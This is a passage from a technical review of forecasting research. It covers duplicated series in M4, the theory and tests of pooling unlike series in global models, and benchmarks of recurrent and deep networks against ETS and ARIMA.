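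Such a strict match should almost never occur between unrelated series, but it occurred for 518 series, or 12% of the daily set. The forecasts for these series were very accurate, with an OWA of 0.092. Across the whole daily set, the correlator improved the team's OWA from 0.995 to 0.903. The entry they submitted scored 0.930, partly because a bug kept the correlator from running on the second half of the series.

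Ingel and colleagues then looked for longer matches and found 1,004 pairs of series that agreed almost perfectly throughout their overlap, sometimes for thousands of days. Some series repeated themselves. One looked like another series cut into three pieces and rearranged.

After the organisers published the dates, the team found that the correlator had used data from the future in 26% of cases. When they limited it to past values, the daily OWA rose from 0.903 to 0.917, so most of the gain remained. A forecaster could not reasonably expect one series to repeat another's past so exactly, and the team suspects that M4's source databases contained duplicated data and wrong starting dates.

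At the same strict threshold, the correlator found a match for 2,535 of the 100,000 series across all frequencies, too few to change the main ranking. ES-RNN's OWA was 0.017 lower than FFORMA's. If the matched series count about as much as the others, ES-RNN's OWA on them would have to be about 0.67 lower than FFORMA's to explain its whole lead. Nothing suggests that it was, and both methods did worse than Naïve2 on the daily data, where the duplicates were most useful.

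ES-RNN and FFORMA gained so little from duplicate series because they predict each series from its own past, without looking up any other series when forecasting. ES-RNN could have exploited a duplicate only by memorising it in the shared weights during training.

The count of near-copies does not cover the subtler leak that Castle and colleagues had warned about, in which a shared model learns from series that end later than the one it forecasts. This can happen even when no two series match closely. Ingel and colleagues recommend that future competitions publish starting dates so that entrants can exclude later data.

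### How typical the M4 data are

Even a correct explanation of the M4 result might not apply to a particular company's data. Some forecasters expect methods to perform similarly across business series if the sample is large enough. Others think each organisation's data are too distinctive for that.

Nikolopoulos and colleagues doubt that M4 represents how companies forecast. Company forecasters know what their series measure and revise their forecasts regularly, whereas M4 asked for a single set of forecasts for anonymous series. A large retailer may also have only a few hours each night to forecast 100,000 to 150,000 products, which rules out some accurate methods. Nikolopoulos and colleagues would prefer a competition with fewer, named series and new forecasts every two or three months. Fry and Brundage object to the choice of frequencies. They mostly forecast daily, hourly or even five-minute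 data, which tend to be noisier than the monthly data that make up almost half of M4.

The tourism data are some evidence that N-BEATS's success did not depend on smooth series. Oreshkin and colleagues classify 94% of M4's monthly series as smooth, but only 49% of the monthly tourism series, and N-BEATS was more accurate than the statistical benchmarks on both.

Neither collection helps with products that often sell nothing. Nikolopoulos and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the items in a typical warehouse have such intermittent demand, and they criticise forecasting competitions for leaving these series out for 40 years.

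## 2020 to 2021: why pooling unlike series can work

The M4 series came from unrelated sources, yet the most accurate methods learned from them together. This conflicted with the usual advice to pool only series that resemble one another. To explain this, Montero-Manso and Hyndman argued that a single model can in principle produce the same forecasts as any collection of local models. When there are many series, it can also be far more complex than each local model without overfitting more.

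### One function can match any set of local forecasts

A forecasting function takes the past values of a series and returns a forecast. A learning algorithm takes data and returns a forecasting function. A local algorithm, such as automatic ETS, receives one series $X_i$ and returns a function $f_i$ for that series. A global algorithm receives the whole set and returns one function $g$ for all of them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that for every local algorithm there is a global one with

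$$g(X_i) = f_i(X_i) \quad \text{for every series in the set}$$

and that the reverse holds too. The series need not be similar.

The reverse is easy to show, because a local algorithm can return the same $g$ for every series. For the main direction, suppose first that no two series have the same history. Then $g$ can be a table that lists each history beside its local forecast. For example, suppose one product sold 10, 12 and 14 units and its local model forecasts 16, while another sold 10, 12 and 8 and its local model forecasts 10. The table has one row for each product. A large enough polynomial or neural network can reproduce any such table.

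The table would fail if two series had identical histories but different forecasts. This can't happen, because a local algorithm given the same data twice returns the same function, which gives the same forecast.

The proof may look like a trick, since a table is useless for any series that isn't in it. But fitting a model to a series and then forecasting with it is already a single calculation that leads from a history to a forecast. Recall the products whose right coefficient was 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest, so that a pooled coefficient of about 0.5 was wrong for all. If the retailer measures sales from each product's normal level, the ratio of the last two values reveals the right coefficient, so the function

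$$g(y_{t-1}, y_t) = y_t \cdot \frac{y_t}{y_{t-1}}$$

is right for both groups. A product that has gone from 100 to 90 gets a forecast of 81, and one that has gone from 100 to 10 gets a forecast of 1. The function has no parameters for individual products and doesn't need to know which group a product belongs to. With noisy data, two values would not be enough to estimate the ratio, and the function would have to use a much longer stretch of history.

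Regression problems in general lack this property. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting ice-cream sales and umbrella sales from the temperature alone. On a hot day the input is the same for both products but the right answers differ, so no single function fits both. If each product's own past sales are also an input, one function can again match the separate models.

The proof also fails when the model uses only recent values. Suppose raincoats and umbrellas both sold 100 units in each of the last three months but had very different sales before that. Local regressions that use the last three months as inputs may forecast 90 for one product and 110 for the other, because the retailer fitted each regression to that product's full history. A global model with the same three inputs must give both products the same forecast. A global model therefore needs more past values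 as inputs than the local models use to be sure of matching them.

A recurrent network's hidden state could supply that memory, but Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that designers often need to add a longer input window.

### Two bounds on overfitting

The second part of the explanation concerns how much larger the error on new data can be than the error on the training data. Suppose a method tries out a list of functions on the training data and keeps the best. The longer the list, the more likely it is that the winner was merely lucky. For $K$ series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman derive an upper limit on the gap $E_{out} - E_{in}$ for each approach, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

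$$\text{Local gap} < \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}_1| + \dots + \log|\mathcal{H}_K| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

$$\text{Global gap} < \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

- $E_{in}$ is the average error on the training data and $E_{out}$ the expected error on new data, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $N$ is the effective length of a series, meaning the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. It is usually less than the actual length, because neighbouring values are correlated.
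- $|\mathcal{H}_i|$ is the number of functions that the local method can choose from for series $i$.
- $|\mathcal{J}|$ is the number of functions that the global method can choose from.
- $\delta$ is the largest probability with which the bound may fail.

The local bound has a term for every series because a local method chooses a model for each one separately. If it picks one of three models for each of 1,000 products, it chooses among $3^{1000}$ combinations. A global method picks one of the three models for all the products, so it has three options.

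The square root in each bound, or gap term, comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a function fixed in advance, the average error over $NK$ independent observations differs from its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2NKt^2}$. If the method chooses from a list of functions, any of them could have an error this far from its expected value, so the bound on the probability is multiplied by the length of the list. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the gap term. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the observations to have the same distribution, so the series can be as different as they like.

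Suppose the retailer has 1,000 products with an effective length of 50 and chooses $\delta = 0.05$. Each local model has three parameters of 8 bits, so it can be any of $2^{24}$ functions, and the 1,000 models together can be any of $2^{24{,}000}$. The gap term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{24{,}000 \log 2 + \log 40}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.41$$

A single global model with 500 such parameters can be any of $2^{4{,}000}$ functions, and its gap term is

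$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}000 \log 2 + \log 40}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.17$$

The global model has more than 160 times as many parameters as each local model, but the local models together have 3,000. With 10,000 products and series of the same length, the local gap would still be 0.41, while the global gap would fall to 0.05.

The numbers are meaningful because each parameter takes only 8 bits. Ordinary software uses 64, which would raise the local gap to 1.15, more than the largest possible error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that their bounds are very loose and use them only to compare methods.

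### Larger models, longer memory and smaller groups

The two gaps are equal when $|\mathcal{J}| = \prod_i |\mathcal{H}_i|$, so a global model can be as complex as all the local models combined. Earlier pooling methods mostly kept the global model as simple as a local one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend making the global model more complex and suggest three ways to do so.

One is to use a nonlinear model, such as a polynomial or a neural network. Another is to lengthen the memory. If an autoregression has one parameter for each past value it uses, the equality becomes

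$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the number of past values in the local model for series $i$ and $G$ is the number in the global model. By this reckoning, 1,000 local models with three past values each are as complex as a global model with 3,000. No retailer has 3,000 months of sales, but it could use 25 of its 36 months in a global regression. A local regression with 25 coefficients and 36 months of data would be hopeless.

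The third way is to divide the series into $P$ groups and train one model for each group. The bound then has a term for each group instead of one for each series. Setting $P = 1$ gives the global approach, and $P = K$ gives the local one. Ten groups, each with a 50-parameter model, have the same gap as a single 500-parameter model.

This calculation applies only if the retailer fixes the groups before looking at the data. Clustering forms groups from the series' own histories, which adds another opportunity to overfit. There are so many possible groupings that a worst-case bound covering all of them would be useless.

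### What the theory leaves open

The bounds assume that the series are independent, but sales of different products are related because the products compete and their sales rise and fall with the economy. If the retailer's 1,000 products carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the global gap in the example would rise from 0.17 to about 0.53. The local gap would also rise, so the global model might keep its advantage, but both bounds would be too loose to be of much use.

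A better bound doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. The comparison of gaps assumes that both approaches fit the training data equally well, but a pooled model that is too simple will fit it worse. In the earlier example, the regression that settles on 0.5 has a small gap but a large error.

The bounds also don't guarantee anything about a particular product. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that when both approaches choose from the same functions, the local one has the better guarantee for any single series considered alone, because it can choose the function that fits that series best. A global model could improve average accuracy across the retailer's whole range and still make worse forecasts for the best-selling product.

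The equivalence proof shows that a suitable global function exists, but not how to find it. A network may have too few weights to represent that function, or training may find a worse one.

### Tests with deliberately crude models

Montero-Manso and Hyndman then tested whether these ideas helped on real data. Their simplest global model was pooled regression, a single linear autoregression fitted by least squares to the data from all the series stacked together. They gave it no information about seasonality and tried every length of memory that the shortest series allowed.

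On the 617 monthly series of M1, pooled regression with 25 past values beat ETS, ARIMA and Theta. It used 25 coefficients for all the series, while automatic ARIMA estimated roughly 1,600. Extending the memory from 12 months to 13 reduced the error by almost 30%. With 13 months, a model can forecast July's sales as June's sales plus last year's change from June to July, which suits both seasonal and non-seasonal products. A model with only 12 months can't calculate that change because it lacks last June's sales.

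The best point on such a curve slightly overstates the accuracy a forecaster could expect, because the forecaster would have to choose the length of the memory before knowing the test results. Results on other collections were less uniform. On the 1,428 monthly series of M3, pooled regression stayed well behind the local methods. A third-degree polynomial did better, and a feed-forward network came close to the local methods. Pooled regression overtook the local methods on M3 only when the researchers gave it a longer memory, which meant leaving out the shorter series.

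The nonlinear models did particularly well on the large M4 collections. A second-degree polynomial with 24 parameters forecast all 23,000 yearly series with a MASE of 3.01, which would have been the second-best yearly score in the competition. The advice about memory failed on two retail collections, of car parts and supermarket products, where a longer memory made the forecasts worse. Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for this. Both collections contain many periods without sales, but pooled regression with a very short memory still beat the local methods on them by a wide margin.

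Pooled regression and ETS differ in more than pooling, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. One test compared the same linear model with and without pooling, on recordings of a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. The pooled version was more accurate for most memory lengths. This is clear evidence that pooling can help, but not that it helps with unlike series, because all the recordings came from the same experiment.

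#### Errors on past and future data

If local methods forecast worse than global models because they overfit, they should fit the training data better. Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared one-step errors on the training and test data for the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions. ETS, ARIMA and Theta tended to have lower training errors than the global models, but their errors rose more from training to test data. Pooled regression had the smallest gap between the two errors, and even a global network with thousands of weights had a smaller gap than the local methods.

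The local models fitted past data well, but their weakness was that they also fitted a good deal of noise. This counts against a common explanation for the success of global networks, that they can learn complex patterns which simple local models miss.

#### Random groups

Montero-Manso and Hyndman also split the 48,000 monthly M4 series at random into ten equal groups and fitted a separate pooled regression to each. This beat both the single pooled regression and the local methods. Series grouped at random are no more alike than those in the whole collection, and the researchers credit the improvement to the added complexity of using ten models.

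I find this result harder to interpret than they do. Ten random samples of 4,800 series should give nearly the same coefficients, and so nearly the same forecasts, unless a few unusual series have a large influence on the fit. A later study found almost no benefit from random groups on the same M4 series.

#### All of M4 at once

In the most demanding test, a single model had to forecast all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly. The shortest series limited it to 12 past values. These are the errors for forecasts one step ahead, so they are not comparable with the official M4 scores:

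| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Global network with added features | 0.760 |
| ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Network for each frequency | 0.763 |
| ETS | 0.764 |
| Theta | 0.775 |
| Global network | 0.815 |
| Pooled regression for each frequency | 0.856 |
| Pooled regression | 0.928 |

Plain pooled regression performed badly in the comparison because it had to apply the same 12 coefficients to hourly and yearly data. Separating the frequencies reduced its error by 8%. The network benefited less from grouping, and it matched ARIMA's accuracy once it received the frequency and a set of descriptive features as inputs.

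The features probably helped for the reason given by the equivalence proof. With only the last 12 values of each series, the network may be unable to tell two different series apart. A feature such as the strength of the trend summarises a series' whole history, so it gives the network information from before those 12 values.

The scale of a series can be informative too. Road occupancy, for example, can never exceed 1, but rescaling every series removes that information from the model's input. Across their collections, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that rescaling lowered a network's MASE by 5% but raised its unscaled absolute error by 2%. When they also gave the network the original scale as an input, it kept the improvement in MASE without the increase in absolute error.

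### Simulated series

With real data, nobody knows exactly how alike the series are. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, controlled this by generating the series themselves, from five processes:

- a linear autoregression on the last three values
- a seasonal autoregression on the value from a year earlier
- the logistic map, a chaotic model of population growth
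- a threshold model, which switches between linear rules when a past value crosses a threshold
- the Mackey-Glass equation, a nonlinear model of white blood cell counts

They built sets of 100 series. In the "alike" sets, every series had the same coefficients and differed only in its random starting point or noise. In the "unlike" sets, each series had its own coefficients. They repeated every test on 1,000 simulated datasets, or on 100 for the last two processes.

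The table gives the average sMAPE in per cent. The alike series had 18 to 60 values and the unlike ones 180 to 600, so errors are comparable within a row but not between rows. The boosted trees are LightGBM, a fast version of the kind of model that sets FFORMA's weights.

| Process | Series | Recurrent network | Boosted trees | Pooled regression | Local autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Alike, short | 18.12 | 19.25 | 17.71 | 19.53 |
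| Seasonal | Alike, short | 4.90 | 5.19 | 4.93 | 7.69 |
| Logistic | Alike, short | 49.21 | 50.43 | 53.37 | 57.67 |
| Threshold | Alike, short | 20.57 | 21.09 | 21.21 | 23.89 |
| Mackey-Glass | Alike, short | 1.47 | 0.89 | 7.13 | 9.22 |
| Linear | Unlike, long | 20.88 | 21.85 | 21.72 | 19.95 |
| Seasonal | Unlike, long | 22.15 | 22.84 | 22.02 | 21.65 |
| Logistic | Unlike, long | 27.54 | 27.45 | 27.63 | 27.56 |
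| Threshold | Unlike, long | 25.93 | 25.82 | 26.67 | 27.16 |
| Mackey-Glass | Unlike, long | 6.76 | 9.59 | 11.95 | 10.87 |

On short, similar series, all three global models beat the local autoregression every time. For the linear process, the local model had exactly the right form, but its error was 10% higher than pooled regression's because 18 values were too few to estimate its coefficients well. With 180 values, the difference almost disappeared (21.22% against 21.07%).

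On long, unlike series, the local autoregression was the most accurate method for the two linear processes and roughly tied for best on the logistic map. The recurrent network and the boosted trees were more accurate than it on the other two processes. For the threshold process, Hewamalage and colleagues also fitted the correct threshold model to each series. Its error was 29.1%, the highest of all the methods, because even 240 values were too few to fit it well. The pooled network was therefore more accurate than the correct local model, even though the series all had different coefficients.

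Series length also mattered in the sets of unlike series. A local autoregression on ten past values was the worst method on the shortest linear series, but it beat every global model when the series had 180 values. Forecasters with varied but short series may therefore still do better by pooling them.

The recurrent network forecast unlike series more accurately than a feed-forward network did. On the Mackey-Glass data, the recurrent network's error was 6.8% and the feed-forward network's was 14.1%. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that only the recurrent network keeps a separate state for each series, which helps it distinguish them. The two networks were also trained differently, so the state may not account for the whole difference in error.

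In another test, the researchers mixed four versions of the logistic map and labeled each series with its version. The labels lowered the recurrent network's error from 38.3% to 36.7% and helped the other nonlinear models too. They made no difference to pooled regression, where a simple label can shift the forecasts up or down but cannot change the coefficients on past values.

The recurrent network was accurate but slow. On one threshold dataset it took three hours to tune and train, compared with 10 seconds for the boosted trees and half a second for pooled regression. The simulated data suited pooling better than the M4 data did. The simulated series were independent, as the bounds assume, and even the sets of unlike series each contained only one type of process.

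### Clusters and localised ensembles

A forecaster who worries about mixing unlike series can group similar series and train a global model on each group. Bandara and colleagues automated this for LSTMs. Their program computes 18 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, then groups the series with a clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of groups.

On the cash machine data from NN5, this lowered the LSTM's mean sMAPE significantly, from 23.46% to 21.66%, close to ETS at 21.46%. When Bandara and colleagues repeated the test from several forecast origins, the gain shrank to about half a percentage point, and ETS's error was more than a point lower. On the CIF data, the clustered version (10.53%) and the single LSTM (10.69%) performed about the same. With so few series, the greater similarity within each cluster may not make up for having less training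 data.

Clustering also requires choosing one group for a series that lies between two. To avoid relying on a single grouping, Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, divided the series into two clusters, then three, and so on up to seven, and trained a global model on each cluster. This gave each series six forecasts, which they averaged.

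This table compares their mean sMAPE, in per cent, with and without groups. The researchers formed the similar groups using dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two series while allowing for stretches in time. On M3 and M4, they built separate models for each of the six domains, even in the versions without groups.

| Method | M3 monthly | M4 monthly | CIF | Tourism | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
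| ETS | 14.14 | 13.53 | 12.18 | 15.07 | 17.46 |
| ARIMA | 14.25 | 13.08 | 11.70 | 16.58 | 17.79 |
| Pooled regression | 14.36 | 13.77 | 12.86 | 15.86 | 17.56 |
| – random groups | 14.27 | 13.73 | 12.64 | 15.79 | 17.59 |
| – similar groups | 14.04 | 12.87 | 12.49 | 15.59 | 17.87 |
| LSTM | 14.82 | 14.21 | 11.47 | 15.99 | 19.80 |
| – random groups | 14.64 | 14.04 | 10.81 | 16.49 | 19.41 |
| – similar groups | 14.14 | 13.48 | 11.10 | 16.46 | 19.40 |

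On M4, grouping series at random improved pooled regression by only 0.3%, while grouping them by similarity improved it by 6.5%. Added complexity alone therefore did very little here, contrary to what the earlier experiment with random groups suggested. The two studies used different error measures and different numbers of groups, which may explain part of the disagreement. Grouping by similarity clearly helped both types of model on M3 and M4. Results on the smaller collections were mixed, and random groups did better than similarity-based ones for the LSTM on CIF.

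Averaging doesn't explain the improvement on M3 and M4. When Godahewa and colleagues averaged five LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights, the error was 14.74% on M3 and 14.39% on M4, about the same as for a single LSTM.

They also tested a general version of Smyl's ensemble of specialists that works with any global model. It usually beat a single global model but did worse than averaging over clusters. On the Wikipedia data, the LSTM did best without clusters, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of the series.

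Godahewa and colleagues conclude that their ensembles outperform ETS and ARIMA on all eight collections. This is true only if one picks the best of many versions for each collection after seeing the results. Some margins are also tiny, such as 17.43% against 17.46% for ETS on the hospital data. None of the LSTM versions beat the better of ETS and ARIMA on M4, tourism or the hospital data.

A simpler remedy, averaging the forecasts of a single global LSTM, ETS and ARIMA, worked about as well as clustering. The average had an error of 12.73% on M4, and adding clusters lowered it only to 12.57%. The researchers did not report the average of ETS and ARIMA alone, so it isn't clear how much the LSTM contributed.

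### When likeness matters

Forecasters who recommended pooling only "related" series had not defined the word. Hewamalage and colleagues call series related if similar processes generated them. This definition suits simulated data, but a retailer doesn't know what process generates its sales. Montero-Manso and Hyndman instead define relatedness through the forecasting model. One way of grouping the series is more related than another if it gives a better bound on out-of-sample error. If two groupings have the same number and size of groups, the one with the lower training error is more related.

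Under the second definition, whether series are related depends on the model. The products with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 are unrelated for a regression on the last value, but related for a network that can estimate from a product's history how quickly its sales return to normal.

Similarity between series therefore matters most when the global model is simple or has a short memory. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), a paper on electricity demand, explains that pooling with a simple linear model is comparable to averaging the local models' parameters. If those parameters are very different, the average may suit none of the series. The paper treats similarity as an assumption of global modelling and, as a compromise, trains one global model for each group of series. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) also warns that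 a global model may miss patterns peculiar to one series. This warning is sound in practice, although the equivalence proof shows that similarity is not a logical requirement.

Differences between the series matter less when the model is flexible and has enough history, or descriptive features, to tell them apart. The choice between local and global models also depends on the number and length of the series. If a retailer has thousands of products with three years of sales each, local models are hard to estimate, while a flexible global model has plenty of data from which to learn different patterns. If the retailer has a few dozen products with long, stable and roughly linear histories, pooling helps less and mixing unlike products can do more harm.

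Two more papers from 2025 use the data to choose how much to pool. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) treats the choice of groups as an optimisation problem with a penalty for each group, and allows any series to keep its own model. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), which deals with products that often have no sales, jointly chooses the amount of pooling and the rate at which the model discounts old data. The two choices affect each other because discounting a product's older sales more heavily leaves less evidence about that product, which strengthens the case for pooling it with the rest.

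## 2019 to 2022: tests against ETS and ARIMA, and the M5 competition

Experts designed ES-RNN and N-BEATS with great care. In a 2019 study, Hewamalage and colleagues tested whether a standard recurrent network, tuned by a program, would forecast better than automatic ETS and ARIMA, a practical question for a company that already uses those methods.

### Standard networks on six collections

The tests used six collections from past contests: the 72 CIF series, the 111 cash machine series of NN5, the monthly series of M3 and M4, 366 monthly tourism series, and 997 of the Wikipedia pages. Each network trained on many series at once, with a separate network for each domain in M3 and M4.

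The networks followed four designs.

- The stacked design reads a window of values at each step and forecasts the whole horizon each time, like Smyl's network for CIF. Training counts the errors at every step.
- An encoder reads one value at a time, and a decoder then forecasts one step at a time, using each forecast as its next input.
- An encoder reads one value at a time, and a linear layer turns its final state into the whole forecast.
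- An encoder reads windows and forecasts in the same way, from its final state only.

Three types of cell (Elman, LSTM and gated recurrent unit) and three training algorithms brought the number of networks to 36. Hewamalage and colleagues ran each network with and without first removing seasonality, which made 72 versions on most collections. On the two daily collections they also tried longer input windows, which raised the number to 90. They tried 38 versions on M4 because running them there took a lot of computation.

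A search program tried 50 combinations of settings for each network, such as the size of the state and the number of layers, and scored them on the last stretch of each series before the test period. The researchers then retrained each network ten times on all the data before the test period, using different random starting weights each time, and took the median of the ten forecasts.

The table gives the mean sMAPE in per cent. The regressions use as many past values as the networks' input windows contain. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest the "recommended LSTM" for general use. It uses the stacked design with LSTM cells, data with seasonality removed, and a training algorithm that sets its own step size.

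| Method | CIF | Wikipedia | M3 | NN5 | Tourism | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 11.70 | 47.96 | 14.25 | 25.91 | 19.74 | 13.08 |
| ETS | 11.88 | 53.50 | 14.14 | 21.57 | 19.02 | 13.53 |
| Local regression | 14.34 | 56.75 | 14.93 | 22.63 | 20.71 | 13.46 |
| Pooled regression | 12.89 | 47.47 | 14.36 | 22.41 | 21.10 | 13.75 |
| Recommended LSTM | 10.40 | 47.14 | 14.44 | 21.61 | 21.12 | 14.13 |
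| Best recurrent network | 10.23 | 45.62 | 14.11 | 21.53 | 19.44 | 13.38 |

The last row has the lowest error on four of the six collections, but it overstates the networks' accuracy, because nobody could have known beforehand which version would do best. If 72 networks were all as good as ETS, and chance independently moved each one's error up or down by about 0.2 points, the best would appear to beat ETS by almost half a point. The real versions resemble one another, so the bias is probably smaller, but some of the margins over ETS are tiny. On M3, only one of 72 versions beat ETS, by 0.03 points. On NN5, two of 90 beat it.

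The CIF result depends less on which network we pick, because all 36 networks that used deseasonalized data beat both ETS and ARIMA there. The recommended LSTM beat both benchmarks on CIF and Wikipedia but lost to at least one of them on the other four collections. This comparison slightly favors the LSTM, since Hewamalage and colleagues chose their recommendation after seeing the results.

They also tested whether the differences were statistically significant. On CIF, M3, M4 and tourism, no network was significantly better than either benchmark. On NN5, some networks significantly beat ARIMA, but none significantly beat ETS. Wikipedia was the only dataset on which any network significantly beat both. CIF has just 72 series, so a network would have needed a very consistent advantage there for the difference to be significant.

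The M4 result is the most damaging for the standard networks, because 48,000 series should have given them plenty to learn from. ARIMA beat all of them overall, and the networks beat both benchmarks only in the microeconomic domain. The best network had a lower mean error than ETS, yet the significance test found it significantly worse. As in M4's own rank test, a few huge errors have little effect on the result, so ETS was presumably more accurate on the typical series, while the network avoided some very bad forecasts. The pattern was reversed on the tourism data, where networks had the lower median error and ETS the lower mean. Hewamalage and colleagues suspect that shared weights suit most series but fail badly on a few unusual ones, and see this as a reason to add some parameters for each series, as Smyl did.

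The type of cell made no significant difference, though LSTMs did best overall and Elman's simple cell did worst. The best network on tourism nevertheless used Elman cells. The decoder was significantly less accurate than the linear layer. The researchers attribute this to errors building up as the network reuses its own forecasts, a problem the Amazon teams had seen little sign of in their own data.

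### Separating pooling from recurrence

This study is more informative than M4 about why global networks work because it includes two linear autoregressions that use the same number of past values, one fitted to each series separately and the other to all the series together. The difference between their results is therefore almost entirely due to pooling.

Pooling reduced the error by 16% on Wikipedia, 4% on M3 and 1% on NN5, but raised it by about 2% on tourism and M4. On CIF, pooling reduced the error by 10% when the researchers used ordinary regression. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, lowered the error of the local models from 14.34% to 11.61%, slightly better than ARIMA, and did not change the pooled error. A penalty is another way to stop a model from overfitting a short series, and on CIF it worked better than pooling.

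Pooling a linear model therefore gave a large gain on one collection out of six. The recommended LSTM was clearly more accurate than pooled regression on CIF and NN5, about as accurate on Wikipedia, M3 and tourism, and less accurate on M4. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks improve accuracy beyond what pooling alone achieves, especially where the series are too varied for a pooled linear model.

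The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the networks also had better-prepared data. The researchers took logarithms and removed seasonality for the recommended LSTM, but only divided each series by its mean for the regressions. Without the seasonal adjustment, the best network scored 13.25% on CIF and 15.26% on M3, both worse than pooled regression. The two networks tested without it on M4 scored 17.71% and 19.47%, against 13.75% for pooled regression. On Wikipedia, NN5 and tourism, the best unadjusted network still beat pooled regression, though it was again only the best of many.

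The networks were also nonlinear, and the study had no pooled feed-forward network for comparison. So even where the LSTM beat the regression, we can't tell whether the recurrent state was responsible or any flexible global model would have done as well.

#### Why pooled regression did worse than before

In this comparison, pooled regression beat both ETS and ARIMA only on the Wikipedia data. It had looked much stronger in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's tests, where 25 past values were enough for it to beat ETS, ARIMA and Theta on the monthly M1 series.

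Part of the reason is the number of past values each model used. Hewamalage and colleagues tried only two lengths, ten past values and the length of the networks' input window. With ten months, a model cannot see the same month of the previous year, and the tourism error was 31.3%, compared with 21.1% for the window length. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had tried every possible length, and their strongest results came from the length that performed best.

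The studies also used different error measures. Montero-Manso and Hyndman mainly used MASE, and the choice of measure can change which of two methods ranks higher. In M4, Theta beat Comb on sMAPE but lost to it on MASE. The third difference is the selection of series. On M3, pooled regression overtook the local methods only after Montero-Manso and Hyndman left out the shorter series to allow a longer memory, while Hewamalage and colleagues kept all the series. On the full M3 set, both studies found that pooled regression trails the local methods.

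#### A recurrent network that did better locally

Mbouopda, Guyet and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental study of time series forecasting methods for groundwater level prediction*, forecast groundwater levels about three months ahead at 1,026 French measuring stations. They trained one DeepAR recurrent network on all the stations and a separate one for each station. The separate networks were significantly more accurate, with or without added data on rainfall and evaporation.

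This shows that a recurrent network does not always need pooling, but the conditions favoured local training. Each station had about 2,200 daily values, far more than the retailer's 36 months. The researchers also used the software's default settings, and a network trained on 1,026 varied stations may need to be larger than one trained on a single station.

The same study found the opposite for NeuralProphet, a model that adds up trend, seasonal and other components. Its global version was the least accurate method when given only past water levels, but the most accurate when also given rainfall data. Without rainfall data, the most accurate method was a linear regression fitted separately to each station. Mbouopda and colleagues did not try fitting one regression to all the stations together.

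### When to remove seasonality

Forecasters had disagreed for decades about whether a neural network can learn seasonality by itself. Hewamalage and colleagues found that it depends on how similar the series' seasonal patterns are.

The networks were significantly more accurate on CIF, M3 and tourism when seasonality was removed first. On M4, the recommended LSTM had an error of 14.13% with this adjustment and 17.71% without it. The adjustment made no significant difference on NN5, and on Wikipedia the networks were significantly more accurate without it.

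The cash machine series all start and end on the same dates and share nearly the same weekly pattern, so one set of weights can learn that pattern. The tourism series are also strongly seasonal, but their patterns, lengths and dates differ. Four of the unadjusted tourism networks had an error of 199.97% on a measure whose maximum is 200%. The Wikipedia pages have little weekly seasonality to remove.

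A longer input window helps a network that has to learn the seasonal pattern itself. On NN5, the error of one LSTM without seasonal adjustment fell from 24.44% to 22.45% when its window grew from just over a week to longer than the forecast horizon. With the adjustment, the longer window made almost no difference (21.53% against 21.59%). A network can in principle retain information about earlier weeks in its hidden state, but this one evidently used those weeks better when they were in the input.

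These results support Bandara and colleagues' advice to leave seasonality in the data only when the forecaster knows the dates and the series have similar seasonal patterns.

### The cost of tuning

Hewamalage and colleagues timed the best network on several collections, giving every method 25 processor cores.

| Collection | Tuning the network | Final training and testing | ARIMA | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
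| CIF, twelve-month horizon | 42 minutes | 20 minutes | 85 seconds | 42 seconds |
| M3, microeconomic | 32 minutes | 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 73 seconds |
| Wikipedia | 3.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes | 8 minutes |
| NN5 | 10.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 18 minutes | 53 seconds |

On NN5, the network took 14.3 hours in total, almost a thousand times as long as ETS, and its mean error was 0.04 percentage points lower. That time covers only the winning version, and identifying that version required running the other 89 as well.

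Most of the computing time for the recurrent networks goes into tuning, which a company doesn't have to repeat for every forecast. On the microeconomic M3 series, the networks' final training and testing took less time than ARIMA. Hewamalage and colleagues think the computing time is acceptable now that companies can rent computing power. That seems right for the Wikipedia dataset but hard to defend for NN5.

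### Deep networks against statistical methods on M3

In their 2022 comparison, Makridakis and colleagues reused the 1,045 monthly M3 series on which local networks had done badly in 2018, this time to test four global networks from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting software. One was DeepAR, which is recurrent. The others were a feed-forward network, a Transformer (which relies on attention instead of recurrence) and WaveNet, a convolutional network first designed to generate sound.

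They trained 50 copies of each network and took the median of their forecasts, first for each network separately and then across all 200 copies. The main statistical competitor was much simpler: the median of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts. The errors below are sMAPE in per cent, and the times exclude tuning.

| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All months | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
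| ETS | 9.09 | 10.68 | 13.72 | 11.17 | 34 minutes |
| ARIMA | 9.55 | 11.03 | 15.36 | 11.98 | 44 minutes |
| ETS and ARIMA combined | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 | 10.97 | 78 minutes |
| DeepAR | 9.23 | 10.91 | 13.60 | 11.25 | 6.3 days |
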